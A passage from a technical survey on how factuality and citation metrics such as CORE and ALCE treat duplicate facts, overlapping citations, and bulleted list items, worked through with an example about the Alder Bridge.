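Here $c$ is the subclaim and $h$ ranges over the trivial facts. Without these weights, the filter would keep as many subclaims as possible. It might keep "Michael Collins was a pilot" over the more specific "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", because the rule allows only one of them and both count equally.

With CORE, the original model's biographies scored 49.6% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. The second score is low both because CORE merges duplicate facts and because it filters out facts that are obviously true of any person. CORE uses an NLI model to detect duplicates, but the choice of model mattered little. Scores for individual biographies correlated at 0.98 or higher across three different NLI models.

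A system can also gain precision by writing very little. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, evaluated systems that explain why a customer might like a product. They extracted statements from real reviews and compared them in pairs with statements from the generated explanations. They measured precision using each generated statement's highest entailment score against any review statement, and recall using each review statement's highest score against any generated one.

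On phones and accessories, an older system called NRT had the best pairwise precision of the six systems, at 24.8%, but a recall of 3.7%. Kabongo and Guigue explain that a system can get high precision from a few statements that are common in reviews. If most reviewers praise how a phone case looks, a system that writes only "The case looks good" will often be right but include almost nothing about what each customer cares about. Removing duplicates wouldn't fix this, because the statement repeats across different outputs.

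The ranking also changed when a language model compared each generated statement with the whole reference explanation:

| System | Pairwise NLI precision | Precision against the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| NRT | 24.8% (highest of six) | 11.1% (lowest) |
| XRec | 10.4% (lowest of six) | 32.3% (highest) |

Kabongo and Guigue attribute this reversal to the difference between judging pairs and judging against the full text. Pairwise comparison does miss evidence that is divided between two review statements. But the two columns also come from different models, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the reversal is due to divided evidence.

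### Merging, joining and counting

A metric that joins several source sentences into one premise should merge duplicates before it chooses which sentences to join, because repeated text can crowd out evidence that the premise needs. Suppose that a metric retrieves the five source sentences most similar to "The Alder Bridge opened in 1932 and carries two railway lines", and the source gives the opening date six times. All five retrieved sentences could give the date, and the classifier would then not receive the sentence about the railway lines.

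Embedding similarity is good for finding possible duplicates but risky for confirming them. "The bridge carries two railway lines" and "The bridge carries three railway lines" have nearly the same wording, and deleting either would hide a conflict in the source. A metric that treats sentences as duplicates only when each entails the other would keep both. The metric should also store where each copy came from, since a user may want to see every passage that supports a statement.

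A joint premise should contain only a few pieces, each of which adds information. If a single piece entails the statement, the metric doesn't need to join any. If none does, the metric can join the best match for each subclaim, or group related passages as Yang and Huang do. Each extra combination adds another chance of a false "entailed" verdict, so developers should set the threshold using the same number of pieces and combinations as the finished metric will test.

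Recall and precision both need a definition of a distinct fact. Dejl and colleagues merge two statements only if each entails the other, so "The bridge carries two railway lines" and "The bridge carries trains" count as two facts. Jiang and colleagues exclude one of the statements if either entails the other, so this pair counts as one fact. Their stricter filter suits precision, where vague restatements can inflate the score. For recall, merging only equivalent statements gives partial credit to an answer that mentions trains but not the number of lines.

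## Overlapping citations and the test for irrelevant ones

When an answer cites several passages for one sentence, a metric needs a way to test whether each passage is relevant. A common method removes one citation and checks whether the others still support the sentence. This fails when two passages supply the same part of the evidence. The remaining citations still support the sentence when either one is removed, so the metric counts both as irrelevant.

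### How ALCE scores citations

The method comes from ALCE, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues. Its citation recall, described earlier, is the share of statements entailed by their cited passages taken together. Let $\phi(P, s)$ be 1 if the passages in $P$ together entail the statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. A statement $s$ that cites the set of passages $C$ has recall $\phi(C, s)$, or 0 if $C$ is empty.

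Citation precision looks at each citation separately. A citation $c$ is "irrelevant" if

$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't entail the statement by itself and the remaining cited passages do. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the average score over all citations. Without the recall condition, citations for an unsupported statement would almost always count as relevant, because the remaining passages wouldn't entail the statement either.

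Suppose an answer says, "The Alder Bridge opened in 1932 and carries two railway lines", and cites three passages. Passages 1 and 2 both give the opening date, and passage 3 gives the number of lines. A perfect classifier would produce these results:

| Passage | Entails the statement alone? | Do the other two entail it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (date) | no | yes | irrelevant |
| 2 (date) | no | yes | irrelevant |
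| 3 (lines) | no | no | relevant |

Recall is 1 and precision is 1/3. But the statement needs one of the two passages about the date, so deleting both "irrelevant" citations would leave only passage 3 and reduce recall to 0. If the answer had cited only passages 1 and 3, both would count as relevant and precision would be 1.

Precision can even be 0 when recall is 1. Suppose the statement also says that the bridge is 400 metres long, and each of three passages gives a different pair of the three facts. Any two passages cover the whole statement and no single passage does, so the test marks all three as irrelevant.

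Repetition isn't penalized, however, when each passage supports the whole statement. Two passages that each give both the date and the number of lines would both pass, because each entails the statement alone. Gao and colleagues intentionally don't require the smallest possible set of citations, because writers often cite extra sources for credibility and readers may want several for an important claim such as medical advice. But under the formula, this tolerance applies only to passages that support the whole statement.

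*InsightRAG* (2026), a paper on automatically writing scientific surveys, still gives the same rule to a language-model judge. A better judge wouldn't solve the problem, since applying the rule correctly to the three passages gives 1/3.

### Removing a passage and removing a fact

The passages that a model chooses from often overlap, so it can cite more than one for the same fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined 200 questions from MMDocRAG, a benchmark in which a model picks its evidence from 15 candidate quotes. In 52% of the questions they could analyse, at least two candidates supported the same required fact. A language model made these annotations, and two people checked a sample. The figure doesn't measure how often models cite the overlapping candidates together.

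Yuan and colleagues also distinguish between removing one passage, which tests whether that passage is necessary, and removing every passage that states a fact, which tests whether the result depends on the fact. In an experiment with long documents, they masked the place where a benchmark located the evidence for an answer. When the document contained a copy elsewhere, GPT-6.1 Sol still answered correctly in 93.8% of 32 cases. After they masked every copy they had found, it answered correctly in 53.1%. Masking only one place would therefore have missed the document's contribution in about 40% of these cases.

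Likewise, for the Alder Bridge, removing passage 1 shows only that the answer has another source for the date. Removing passages 1 and 2 together leaves the date without support, so one of them has to stay.

### ALCE's check against people

Gao and colleagues had annotators judge citations in a sample of answers from two language models. The questions came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5, which draws on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For recall, the annotators saw a statement with all its cited passages. For precision, they saw one passage at a time and decided whether it supported the statement fully, partially or not at all. The table compares the automatic verdicts with the annotators' judgments.

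| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that matched people's | 85.1% | 77.6% |
| Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Flagged problems that people confirmed | 84.2% | 66.1% |
| Real problems that the metric flagged | 82.3% | 75.6% |

"Problems" are statements with insufficient citations in the first column and irrelevant citations in the second. People therefore disagreed with the metric on about a third of the citations it marked irrelevant.

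Gao and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the NLI model, which can't detect partial support. That is only part of the explanation, because in the Alder Bridge example every NLI verdict is correct and the test still rejects two useful passages. The test doesn't check whether a passage entails part of the statement, so it would make the same mistake with a more accurate classifier. Other false alarms may come from recall. If the classifier wrongly labels a statement as unsupported by its passages taken together, every citation for it scores 0. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms had each cause.

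ALCE's average scores were much closer to people's than its verdicts on individual citations were. Excluding reranked answers, which the metric had helped to select, ChatGPT's citation precision on ASQA was 76.6% according to people and 74.4% according to ALCE. For the smaller model Vicuna-13B on ELI5, the figures were 19.2% and 18.1%. Missed problems offset many of the false alarms in an average, but that doesn't help a user who wants to know which citation to delete.

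### Two rules for human judges

The annotators' rule was more lenient than the automatic test. They counted a citation as precise if all the cited passages together fully supported the statement and that citation's passage supported at least part of it.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use a stricter rule. A citation that fully supports its statement always counts. One that partially supports it counts only if the cited pages together give full support and no single page does so alone. If $T_{fs}$ and $T_{ps}$ are the numbers of full and partial citations that count, and $N$ is the number of all citations, then

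$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Their example is a sentence about two health benefits of cycling, with one cited page for each benefit. They argue that a system shouldn't lose marks for combining information from different sources, even though neither page alone supports the whole sentence.

To compare the rules, add passages 4 and 5, each of which gives both the date and the number of lines:

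| Passages cited | ALCE, automatic | ALCE, human rule | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both human rules accept the two passages about the date in the second row. If the answer also cites passage 4, ALCE's human rule still accepts passage 1 because it supports part of the statement, but Liu and colleagues' rule rejects passage 1 because the reader can check the whole statement in passage 4.

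Some of ALCE's measured false alarms may therefore be disagreements about the rule. If an answer cites passages 1 and 4, the automatic test rejects passage 1 but ALCE's annotators accept it, so the rejection counts as an error. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the rejection would be correct. The 66.1% figure could be higher if measured against labels that follow their rule, although the citations in the second row would still be false alarms.

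### Whether a reader wants the extra source

A second source for the date lets a reader confirm it independently, and it still helps if the first source is unreliable or unavailable. This matters more for a drug dose than for the age of a bridge. But each extra citation also gives the reader more to open and read, which is the reason Gao and colleagues give for measuring precision. Liu and colleagues use the extreme example of an answer that cites every page on the internet for every sentence. Its recall would be high, but nobody could use the citations.

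The choice matters in practice when a metric is used as a training signal. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) uses ALCE's test to add a fixed reward $w$ for each relevant citation and subtract $w$ for each irrelevant one. Citing passages 1 and 3 earns $2w$. Adding passage 2 changes the total to $w - 2w = -w$, so a model learns to cite the date only once. But citing passages 4 and 5 earns the full $2w$, although passage 5 adds nothing new either.

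*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on training search agents, uses a stricter and more consistent rule. Its reward prompt treats a citation as redundant if it repeats information from another citation, no matter how much of the answer it supports. Passage 2 would be redundant given passage 1, and passage 5 given passage 4. This rule suits a product that needs short reference lists, but it would discourage a model from giving two independent sources for a medical claim.

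### Later definitions of relevance

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, identify the problem with overlapping passages and change the test to fix it. A citation $c$ is relevant if it entails the statement alone, or if it completes some group of the other citations that isn't sufficient without it:

$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 1 \quad\text{or}\quad \phi(C', s) = 0 \text{ and } \phi(C' \cup \{c\}, s) = 1 \text{ for some } C' \subseteq C \setminus \{c\}$$

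Passage 3 alone doesn't entail the Alder Bridge statement, but passages 1 and 3 together do, so passage 1 is relevant. Passage 2 is relevant for the same reason, and precision rises from 1/3 to 1.

The paper's text states the condition $\phi(C', s) = 0$, but its printed formula omits it. The condition is necessary because, without it, a passage about a different bridge would count as relevant whenever the answer also cited passages 1 and 3, which are sufficient whatever else the premise contains.

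The new test raised GPT-3.5's precision from 51.9% to 67.6% on ASQA and from 24.9% to 47.2% on ELI5. It should never lower precision, since every citation that passes ALCE's test also passes this one. But precision fell for some models on a third dataset, from 79.8% to 75.9% for a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. The two calculations must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in how they treat statements that the citations don't support. That difference, rather than overlapping passages, may also explain part of the gains on ASQA and ELI5.

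Searching for suitable groups also takes more computation and raises the risk of a false "entailed" verdict. With three citations, each one has up to four groups to test, including the empty group, and with ten, each has up to 512.

*ALiiCE* (2024) applies ALCE's test to smaller claims, which it gets by splitting a sentence according to where its citations appear. If the citations to passages 1 and 2 follow the date and the citation to passage 3 follows the railway lines, each passage entails the claim it is cited for and precision is 1. If all three citations come at the end of the sentence, their positions don't show where to split it, and precision is 1/3 again. Models often put citations at the end of sentences. In one test with GPT-3.5 on ELI5, only 8% of the answers had citations within sentences.

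For GPT-3.5's ASQA answers with such citations, *ALiiCE* gave a precision of 74.2%, compared with 67.2% under ALCE. Recall was lower, at 75.4% compared with 80.4%, because *ALiiCE* requires each claim to be supported by the citations attached to it and doesn't count evidence cited elsewhere in the sentence.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WebCiteS*, drop the removal test altogether. They split each sentence into subclaims and count a citation as correct if the passage entails the whole sentence, or entails at least one subclaim without contradicting the sentence. The table applies the two redefinitions that don't depend on where the citations appear:

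| Passages cited | ALCE | Qian and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, nothing supports the claim about the railway lines, but Deng and colleagues give both citations full marks for supporting the date. They use a separate score to measure whether the citations support the entire sentence, so their precision figure is incomplete without it.

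They also redefine recall as the share of all supporting passages that the sentence cites. If the model received only passages 1, 2 and 3, citing passages 1 and 3 would give a recall of 2/3, and adding passage 2 would raise it to 1. ALCE penalises the same addition. Two benchmarks that both report "citation precision" and "citation recall" can therefore reward opposite citation behaviour.

Deng and colleagues tested their method on Chinese search summaries in which people could cite several documents per sentence. When the method split sentences into subclaims, it recovered 82.3% of the human citations, up from 73.4%. The share of its citations that matched human ones stayed at 81.7%. The gain is direct evidence that a classifier misses useful citations when it tests only whole sentences.

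ALCE's recall gives a yes-or-no verdict, so it scores partial support the same as none. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) distinguishes partial support from none by asking a language-model judge to choose one of three grades. However, the judge's instructions allow full support when the text backs "most information" in the statement, so a sentence with a small unsupported detail could still get the top grade.

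### CiteEval's case against entailment

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that entailment is a poor measure of citation quality even when the classifier is right. They object mainly that metrics like ALCE use only the passages an answer cites. A science fiction script may get full marks for entailing a sentence about inertia, even if the system also retrieved a physics textbook. A passage that supports half a sentence gets no credit, even if it is the best source the system had.

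They also object to scoring every sentence, because some repeat the user's question or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences, and no retrieved passage is the right citation for those. Finally, a yes-or-no verdict treats a redundant citation and a misleading one as equally bad.

To build an alternative, they collected human judgements of 1,200 answers from four language models, with three annotators for each answer. The annotators first decided whether each sentence came from the retrieved passages, and 87.0% did. For those sentences, they listed the changes that would improve the citations and then rated the original citations from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings was 0.774, where 1 is perfect agreement.

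Annotators left 67.8% of citations as they were. The rest of their edits give some evidence on whether people want redundant sources:

| Edit | Share |
|---|---|
| Add missing evidence | 11.3% |
| Delete a misleading citation | 6.9% |
| Add a source for credibility | 6.7% |
| Delete a redundant citation | 4.5% |
| Add a better source | 1.4% |
| Delete an inferior source | 1.3% |

Annotators deleted redundant citations less often than they added a source for credibility to citations that already covered the essential evidence. The instructions offered both options, so how often annotators chose each one partly reflects how the team described it. Still, the results don't support a rule that always treats overlap as a fault. The rating scale also allowed a 4 despite a slightly unnecessary citation.

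The team's automatic metric, CiteEval-Auto, uses GPT-4o to follow the same steps. It identifies the sentences that need citations, proposes edits and produces a rating. The table shows how well different metrics correlated with the human ratings on 1,000 of the answers. AttriScore classifies each citation separately, and LQAC is a version of ALCE's metrics that gives credit for partial support. "Adapted" means that Xu and colleagues changed the metric to score individual statements.

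| Metric | Model | Single statements | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE recall | T5-XXL | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| ALCE precision, adapted | T5-XXL | 0.416 | 0.256 |
| AttriScore, strict version | GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.221 |
| LQAC recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| LQAC precision, adapted | GPT-4o | 0.468 | 0.147 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |

CiteEval-Auto had an advantage because its prompt contains the guidelines that the annotators followed. A metric based on a different idea of a good citation would correlate less well with these ratings even if it applied that idea perfectly. The choice of model also matters, but it can't fully explain the differences between metrics. Although LQAC precision uses GPT-4o and credits partial support, it did worse than ALCE precision on whole answers.

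Much of the correlation also seems to come from detecting missing citations. When the team excluded sentences without citations, CiteEval-Auto's correlation on single statements fell from 0.731 to 0.469, and ALCE recall's fell from 0.409 to 0.227. Judging the citations a model did provide is harder, and this is where overlap matters. Since redundant citations were uncommon in these answers, the results are weak evidence of how well any of the metrics handles them.

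### Scoring support and surplus separately

A single precision score can't show both whether a citation supports the statement and whether the answer could do without it. A metric can instead report the share of citations that support at least one subclaim and, separately, how many could be removed together without losing any support. For passages 1, 2 and 3, every citation supports something and one is surplus. A developer can then decide whether a surplus source is a fault, without telling users that both sources for the date are irrelevant.

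*DeepTRACE* (2025) measures something close to the second number. Its "source necessity" score is meant to be the share of an answer's sources that belong to a smallest set supporting all its supported statements. If the date and the number of lines were separate statements, passages 1 and 3 would form such a set, as would passages 2 and 3, giving a score of 2/3. But *DeepTRACE* looks for the set with a minimum vertex cover algorithm, which solves a different problem. Passages 4 and 5 each support both statements, so one of them is enough, but a minimum vertex cover has two members. With only three citations, a metric can avoid this error by testing all seven possible combinations.

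The first number needs careful interpretation when a subclaim depends on two passages together, as in the earlier example about the capital of a country. Neither passage alone entails the subclaim, so Deng and colleagues' rule would reject both. Qian and colleagues' test, applied to each subclaim, would accept both because each passage supplies evidence the other lacks.

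## Bullet points, headings and other fragments

A language model could also give its answer about the Alder Bridge as a list:

> Key facts about the Alder Bridge:
> - Opened in 1932
> - Two railway lines
> - A footpath

A person would read this as making the same three claims as the sentence, so the first two items are supported and the footpath isn't. To reach those verdicts, a metric has to find the three items and connect each one to the lead-in, which is the heading or sentence before the list that supplies what the items leave out. The classifier then has to judge text that isn't a full sentence.

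### Three separate problems

Sentence splitters rely heavily on final punctuation, which list items often lack. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present Claimify, a method that uses a language model to extract claims from text. They tested it on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and noticed that NLTK, a common language-processing toolkit, would treat a list of unpunctuated items as one sentence. Other programs cut the text at every line break, or keep only the first line. The choice affects the score even if every later verdict is correct:

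| Treatment of the list | Statements | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Items fused | one, containing the lead-in and all three items | 0 of 1 supported |
| Cut at every line break | the lead-in and three bare items | no statement is a complete claim |
| Only the first line kept | the lead-in | nothing to check |
| Cut into items, each with its lead-in | three | 2 of 3 supported |

Even a correctly separated item may lack context. "Opened in 1932" has no subject, so it is unclear what opened. "A footpath" has no verb, so it could mean that the bridge carries a footpath, crosses one or replaced one.

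The form of an item can also cause trouble when nothing important is missing. The classifier learned mainly from whole sentences. Missing context and unfamiliar form often occur together, but either can occur alone:

| | Names the bridge | Doesn't name the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | The Alder Bridge opened in 1932. | It opened in 1932. |
| Fragment | Alder Bridge: opened 1932 | Opened in 1932 |

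Each problem needs its own fix. Even with better splitting or training on fragments, the classifier still can't identify which bridge an item describes. Adding the bridge's name to a fused list still means the classifier gives one verdict for three claims.

### Supported claims that fail

Metropolitansky and Larson had a problem with missing context when they used an NLI model to check whether extracted claims followed from the original answers. In one case the premise was "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the hypothesis was "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998". The model returned neutral, which is reasonable for the two sentences in isolation because it is unclear from the premise what "it" refers to. But this was clear from the previous sentence in the answer, so the claim was supported.

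Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand. The NLI model's labels differed from theirs on 32 claims when the premise was a single sentence, and on 12 when the premise also included the question and the surrounding text. But the longer premise often exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens, and cutting it to fit could remove context needed to judge the claim. The model also did poorly on claims that combined information from several places.

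In the Plankalkül example, the context is missing from the premise, not the hypothesis. This can also happen in a factuality metric that splits its source into single sentences, as SummaC does. The second sentence about the Alder Bridge is "It carries two railway lines." If a repair expands the item "Two railway lines" to "The Alder Bridge carries two railway lines", that source sentence alone no longer entails it, because "it" could refer to any bridge. The original fragment might have passed, since the source sentence contains the same three words. A metric that restores context to the output must therefore also restore it to the source, for example by keeping neighbouring sentences together. This also applies when the source is a list, such as a table of specifications under the name of a bridge.

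*A Linguistic Investigation of Machine Learning based Contradiction Detection Models* (Pielka, Rode and colleagues, 2022) found that a German model, which labels pairs of texts "contradiction" or "no contradiction", made errors on incomplete sentences. In one pair, the premise is a complaint that a bed sheet feels like plastic, and the hypothesis is just "Passt genau!" ("Fits perfectly!"). The model labelled the pair "contradiction", but the correct label is "no contradiction" because an unpleasant sheet can still fit. The error could have come from the missing subject or from the contrast between praise and complaint, and the study didn't separate such causes.

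Pielka and colleagues didn't count how often this happened. The mistake also wouldn't affect a factuality metric with two labels, because the review doesn't support "Fits perfectly!" either way. The example is evidence that classifiers can misread fragments, but not that they reject fragments the source supports.

### Unsupported items that pass

A fragment often leaves out part of what the item means, which makes it easier to support. For example, an answer about the Alder Bridge might include the item "Opened in 1932" and cite the passage "The Elm Bridge opened in 1932." The passage doesn't support the claim that the Alder Bridge opened that year, but the item could pass because it doesn't name the bridge. Similarly, "A footpath", meaning that the bridge has one, could pass if the source mentions only a footpath that follows the river below the bridge.

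The classifier may have learned from SNLI's photo captions to treat a noun phrase as a claim that something is present. As a caption, "A footpath" means roughly that there is a footpath in the picture. On that reading, it follows from any source that mentions a footpath anywhere.

De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, found that an NLI model could give a high entailment score to text that hardly makes sense. They had two language models extract facts from 30 short passages as triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A fixed template then turned each triplet into text, and an NLI model trained on MNLI compared it with the original passage. One triplet had no object, so its text read "Bar is at". It still received a high entailment score, although people tended to label such malformed triplets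 as wrong.

De Santis and colleagues think the model was responding to words that appeared in both texts. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by replacing the shared words with synonyms.

The study also doesn't report how often malformed text passed. Across two datasets and two language models, the NLI model labelled as entailed between 0% and 86% of the triplets that people had marked wrong. But many of those triplets were wrong for reasons other than being malformed. For example, one passage says that a sales associate accused a girl of stealing, and the NLI model accepted the claim that she stole. The study therefore shows that a meaningless fragment can pass, but not how common this is for ordinary list items.

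### Entailment for unfinished sentences

"Bar is at" has no correct verdict under the usual definition of entailment because it makes no complete claim. In *PrefixNLI*, which aims to catch errors while a language model is still writing, Harary and colleagues propose a definition for prefixes, meaning the beginnings of texts. A source entails a prefix if the source would entail some sensible completion of it. By this definition, a passage that gives a bar's location entails "Bar is at".

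They built test data from summaries with known errors. Any prefix that stops before the first error counts as entailed, and any that includes the whole error counts as not entailed. They then trained a small model, MiniTrue, on complete texts and trained a copy of it further on prefixes. The table shows F1 scores for detecting unsupported prefixes on two test sets.

| Model | Prefixes from SummEdits | Prefixes from RAGTruth |
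|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| MiniTrue | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| MiniTrue with prefix training | 78.1 | 47.6 |

The difference was largest for prefixes that covered less than about a third of a sentence, where MiniTrue had an F1 of 4.9 and the version with prefix training had 27.0. The unfamiliar form isn't the only reason for the low scores, because F1 depends on how common errors are and a short prefix is less likely to contain one. The extra training also improved results on full sentences, so some of the gain may come from seeing more examples of errors rather than from learning to handle incomplete text.

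These results support training a classifier on the kind of text it will judge, but prefix training would need changes to work on lists, because list items more often lack their beginning than their end. The definition is also too lenient for a finished item, since it accepts any text with a sensible completion that the source entails. If the source mentions a footpath by the river, the item "A footpath" would pass because it can be completed as "A footpath follows the river". A model trained for list items would need examples labelled according to what each item means under its lead-in.

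### How ALCE handles lists

ALCE, the citation benchmark, cuts each output at the first line break before scoring it. Gao and colleagues introduced this rule because models without instruction training sometimes added irrelevant text on later lines. But the rule also removes the list from a bulleted answer. If the answer began with the line "Key facts about the Alder Bridge:", only that line would remain, and it would score 0 because it has no citation. If the first line were a supported sentence with a correct citation, the answer would get full marks even if every bullet below it were invented.

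One of ALCE's three datasets, QAMPARI, is designed to elicit lists. Its questions have many short answers, such as the films in which the actor Gong Li appears, and the models give them on one line, separated by commas. The benchmark treats each name as a statement. "Mulan" alone can't be true or false, so the metric has to turn it into a claim that can be.

Two public scripts that run the same kind of citation test, *run_eli5_eval.py* and *evaluator.py*, supply the missing context by putting the question in front of the name. The hypothesis becomes "Which films have Gong Li as a member of their cast? Mulan". This still isn't a statement, and both scripts classify it with the released TRUE model, which was trained mostly on statements. "Gong Li is a member of the cast of Mulan" would be closer to its training data.

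Both scripts split the answer into items at commas, which breaks names that contain a comma. "The Good, the Bad and the Ugly" becomes two items. If the citation follows the full title, "The Good" has no citation and automatically scores 0.

Numbered lists on a single line can cause another error, because a sentence splitter may treat "1." as a sentence. A list of three supported items would then count as six statements, three of them without citations, so its citation recall would be at most 50%. *run_eli5_eval.py* avoids this by deleting stray numbers. The general citation test in *evaluator.py* has no such filter and by default scores only the first three sentences, which would be "1.", the first item and "2." if the splitter separates the numbers.

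ALCE's scores on QAMPARI are low, but format may have little to do with it:

| ChatGPT with five passages | Citation recall |
|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 73.6% |
| ELI5 (how and why questions) | 51.1% |
| QAMPARI (lists) | 20.5% |

Only 20.8% of the names that ChatGPT listed matched a correct answer. If most of the names are wrong, the cited passages usually can't support them, so even a perfect metric would give a low score. This was partly a retrieval problem, since the top five passages contained only about a third of the answers that QAMPARI's scoring looks for. Gao and colleagues compared their metric with human judgements on the other two datasets but not on QAMPARI, so we can't tell how many supported items the metric rejected.

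### Splitting along the structure of the list

The simplest fix is to separate the list items before splitting the text into sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson cut each answer at its line breaks, then ran NLTK on each line. They joined any piece shorter than five characters to the piece after it, so a stray "1." rejoins its item. For the Alder Bridge list, this produces the lead-in and three separate items.

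Splitting at line breaks can create new fragments, because text copied from an email or a PDF may have breaks in the middle of sentences. A parser that recognises bullets, numbers and indentation is safer, but it relies on the model using a format the parser recognises.

Models don't always use the requested format, even with explicit instructions. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, with instructions on what format to use. GPT-5.4 produced the expected structure 87.2% of the time, and Ministral 3 8B 45.7%. The most common mistake was the wrong kind of list, such as one with sub-items where the question called for a flat one. A flexible parser could still read many of these lists, so the figures don't measure how often parsing fails in general. But they suggest that a metric shouldn't depend on one exact format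 and should report any text it couldn't divide instead of silently dropping it.

### Attaching the lead-in

After finding the items, the metric can add the lead-in to the start of each one, producing "Key facts about the Alder Bridge: Two railway lines". The text now includes the name of the bridge the item is about, although it still isn't a sentence.

Sub-items in nested lists need more context than the lead-in provides. An example answer in *ListQA* lists award nominations for the film *John Wick: Chapter 4*, with the recipient and result under each award. The sub-item "result: Won" appears under two awards, so a metric has to add the names of both the film and the award to check either one.

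Leaving out the lead-in can also change what an item means. Under "The Alder Bridge has never carried:", the item "Road traffic" means that the bridge has never carried road traffic. A source that says the bridge used to carry cars contradicts this claim, but it could easily entail the item on its own. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "Investing in renewable energy sources", which might be a recommendation or a report of what a company has done. Only a report can be checked against a source.

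Their own system could miss the lead-in of a long list, because it looked at only the five sentences before each item when rewriting it. If every item is one sentence, those five sentences no longer include the lead-in from the sixth item onwards. DnD, another extraction method they tested, takes its context from the paragraph containing the sentence and treats every line break as the end of a paragraph, so an item on its own line gets no lead-in. A metric can avoid both problems by storing the lead-in with each item when it parses the list.

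The main risk of attaching a lead-in to every item is that any error in the lead-in makes all the items fail. Suppose a list of three items begins "Key facts about the Alder Bridge, the oldest bridge in the county:" and the source supports two of the items but doesn't give the bridge's age relative to others. With the full lead-in attached, all three items fail, for a score of 0 out of 3. If the metric instead checks the claim about age once and attaches only the bridge's name to the items, two of the four claims pass.

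### Rewriting items as full sentences

Decontextualisation goes further and rewrites each item so that it makes sense alone. "Two railway lines" becomes "The Alder Bridge carries two railway lines." This restores the context and gives the classifier a normal sentence. RARR, a 2023 system that looks for evidence for a model's output and revises what it can't support, rewrites sentences this way before automatically checking whether the evidence entails them. Both of the scripts described above list decontextualisation as an option in their citation test, but the code for that test never uses the setting.

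A language model usually does the rewriting. It reads the item together with the question, the lead-in and the nearby text, works out what any missing or vague words refer to, and writes a full sentence with those details filled in. A mistake at any step can add a claim that wasn't in the original answer.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four methods that split and rewrite sentences. They used a language model to check whether each resulting claim followed from the original sentence, its context and the question.

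| Method | Context available for rewriting | Claims that followed from the original |
|---|---|---|
| DnD | the same paragraph, ending at a line break | 89.1% |
| SAFE | the whole answer | 96.6% |
| Claimify | five sentences before | 99.0% |
| VeriScore | three sentences before and one after | 99.2% |

About one in nine of DnD's claims added or changed something. DnD had the least context when the text was a list, but the methods also use different prompts, so the table doesn't show that context caused the difference. It also doesn't separate mistakes in rewriting from mistakes in splitting. VeriScore's figure is high, but it extracted far fewer claims than the others and left out much of the checkable content.

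Some of the errors involved lists. One list item described the instruments on the Curiosity rover, and the extracted claim called it "NASA's Curiosity rover", which is true but wasn't in the answer. If the source doesn't mention NASA either, a strict metric would reject the claim and lower the answer's score for a word the rewriter added. In another case, "these technologies" referred to an item about digital health, but the rewriter linked the phrase to the wrong technologies. This kind of error can let an unsupported item pass if the source happens to support the rewritten version.

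Too little context also causes errors. To measure this, Metropolitansky and Larson had a language model rewrite each extracted claim with as much context as possible. They searched the web for evidence on each version separately and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and search engine. Some of these differences probably arose because the two searches found different pages. But all four extraction methods had already tried to add the necessary context, so bare list items might do worse.

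To limit the damage, the metric can check that the original item, with its lead-in and context, entails the rewritten sentence, and go back to the simpler joined version if it doesn't. Claimify puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so if a claim fails, the metric can test whether those words are responsible. The bridge's name has to stay even if it is bracketed, because without it the item could pass on evidence about another bridge.

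Some items have no single correct rewriting. Claimify did not choose between two readings of "The development of hydrogen and biofuels as alternative fuels for transportation and industry", which could mean that both fuels serve both purposes or that hydrogen is for transportation and biofuels are for industry. Leaving such items unresolved is better than guessing, but a metric that drops them makes the answer look better or worse than it is. The metric should report how many items it could not score.

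### Judging an item within the whole response

A metric can avoid rewriting by giving the checker the whole response and having it judge one item at a time. This is difficult with an ordinary NLI model because it accepts only a premise and a hypothesis. If the metric adds the response to the hypothesis, one verdict again covers the entire list, and the unsupported footpath makes the other items fail.

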